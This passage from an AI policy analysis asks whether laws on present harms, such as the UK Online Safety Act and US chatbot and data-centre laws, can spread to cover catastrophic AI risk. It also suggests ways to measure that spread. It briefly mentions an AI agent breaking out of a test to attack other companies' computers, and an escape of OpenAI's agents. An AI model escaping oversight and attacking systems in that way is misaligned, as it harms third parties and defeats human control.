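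The law that followed covered much more than self-harm. It requires platforms to assess and take steps against the risks of illegal content and material harmful to children. It also lets the regulator, Ofcom, demand information and impose large fines. Ministers can add to the list of priority offences without a new Act. After people used the Grok chatbot to make sexual images of real people, the government moved to bring AI chatbots more fully under the law. A campaign about children and social media had helped create a system that politicians could extend to a technology few of them had considered when the campaign began.

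The system has also survived strong opposition. Users avoid its age checks with software that hides their location, Wikipedia sued the government, and more than half a million people signed a petition for repeal. Parliament debated and rejected repeal, and the government kept adding to the law in 2026. Broad support for protecting children probably helped. An obscure technical law on testing AI models would have fewer defenders if a future government wanted to repeal it.

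This is good evidence that a law can grow, but weaker evidence that one death can start the process. The government published its first proposals on internet safety in October 2017, a month before Molly Russell died. Her case seems to have strengthened and directed an existing policy, much as the 2026 attack on the benefits system sped up an existing cybersecurity bill.

The Online Safety Act now covers more kinds of technology, but it still deals mainly with what people see, share or create online. An AI agent that breaks out of a test and attacks another company's computers can do great damage without showing anyone harmful content. When British politicians wanted to act on that sort of danger in 2026, they turned to the cybersecurity bill and an international agreement through the G20, not to the Act.

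Ofcom has staff who know how to question technology companies, check their risk assessments and punish them for breaking the rules, and Parliament could still give it similar duties for advanced AI. If it did, the campaign for child safety would have made rules on catastrophic risk easier to introduce.

### Data centres

Data centres are a harder case for anyone who hopes that concern will spread to severe risks. Local campaigns against them stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in the United States in 2025, and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 49 percent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area in early 2026, while 21 percent supported them. It also reports that 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate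 AI.

The new state laws address complaints about data centres but do little about AI itself. Oklahoma legislators voted to make electricity companies charge data centres for the costs the centres create, including costs that remain if a centre closes. Alabama introduced official reviews of large electricity contracts, and Idaho limited where data centres can buy water for cooling. None of Brennen's four categories (protection from higher bills, oversight, smaller tax breaks and pauses in construction) includes a safety standard for the AI models that data centres run.

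Laws that make AI companies pay for their own power and stop draining local water supplies could make AI development easier, because many residents would lose their main reason to object. That would be a success for the residents, but it would remove most of the pressure that campaigners hoped would slow AI.

A pause in construction comes closer to what people who fear catastrophe want, because companies need computing power to train and run advanced models. Dozens of American cities have introduced temporary pauses, but a statewide pause would be harder for companies to avoid. Legislators in Maine and New York passed bills for one, but Maine's governor vetoed that state's bill, and New York's governor had not decided by early July. Even a national pause would not ensure that anyone used the extra time to make AI safer.

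Rules about data centres could still help governments enforce a limit on training very large AI models. They would need to know where companies could train such models, and each site's electricity use gives a rough idea of that. But governments collect information under the new laws to protect customers and water supplies. Officials would have to share it with an agency that understood AI, and that agency would need the power to act.

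### How to recognise spillover

Trippenbach and colleagues' plan depends on rules about present harms being extended to cover catastrophic ones. A growing number of AI laws isn't enough to show that this is happening. A researcher could start by reading each law to see which dangers it requires developers to consider.

In July 2026 California legislators were considering a bill to add pre-release risk assessments to the state's law on companion chatbots. If they pass it and later extend the assessments to cyberattacks or loss of control, that will be good evidence of spillover in this one case. If the assessments only ever cover sexual content and self-harm, the law will be stricter but will cover no new kinds of harm.

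Comparing states would give stronger evidence. Suppose that by 2029 half of the states that passed chatbot laws in 2026 have also passed laws on frontier models, compared with a fifth of the rest. The difference could come from spillover, or from some legislatures passing more technology laws than others. A fairer comparison would match each state that has a chatbot law with one that doesn't, but that has the same party in power and passes about as many AI laws. Researchers would also have to exclude California and New York, which acted on both subjects in 2025, too close together to show clearly whether one law led to the other.

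Researchers could also follow the people involved. If legislators who sponsored chatbot bills later sponsor frontier AI bills, and say that learning about chatbots changed their minds, that is stronger evidence of a connection than a similar pattern in state totals. To look for the same effect among the public, a campaign group could ask people who signed a petition about children to support independent tests of advanced models a few months later, and compare their responses with those of similar people who never received the first petition. The comparison should include people who refuse or ignore the second request, because a few enthusiastic converts can make a weak effect look strong.

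A frontier AI law that follows a chatbot law may result more from an event in between, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents, than from the chatbot law itself. The bills that congressional Democrats are preparing for January will be especially hard to interpret because they combine consumer protection with tests of advanced AI. Records of drafts, hearings and meetings could help show whether public pressure over present harms led legislators to add the tests, or whether experts and legislators had wanted them from the start.
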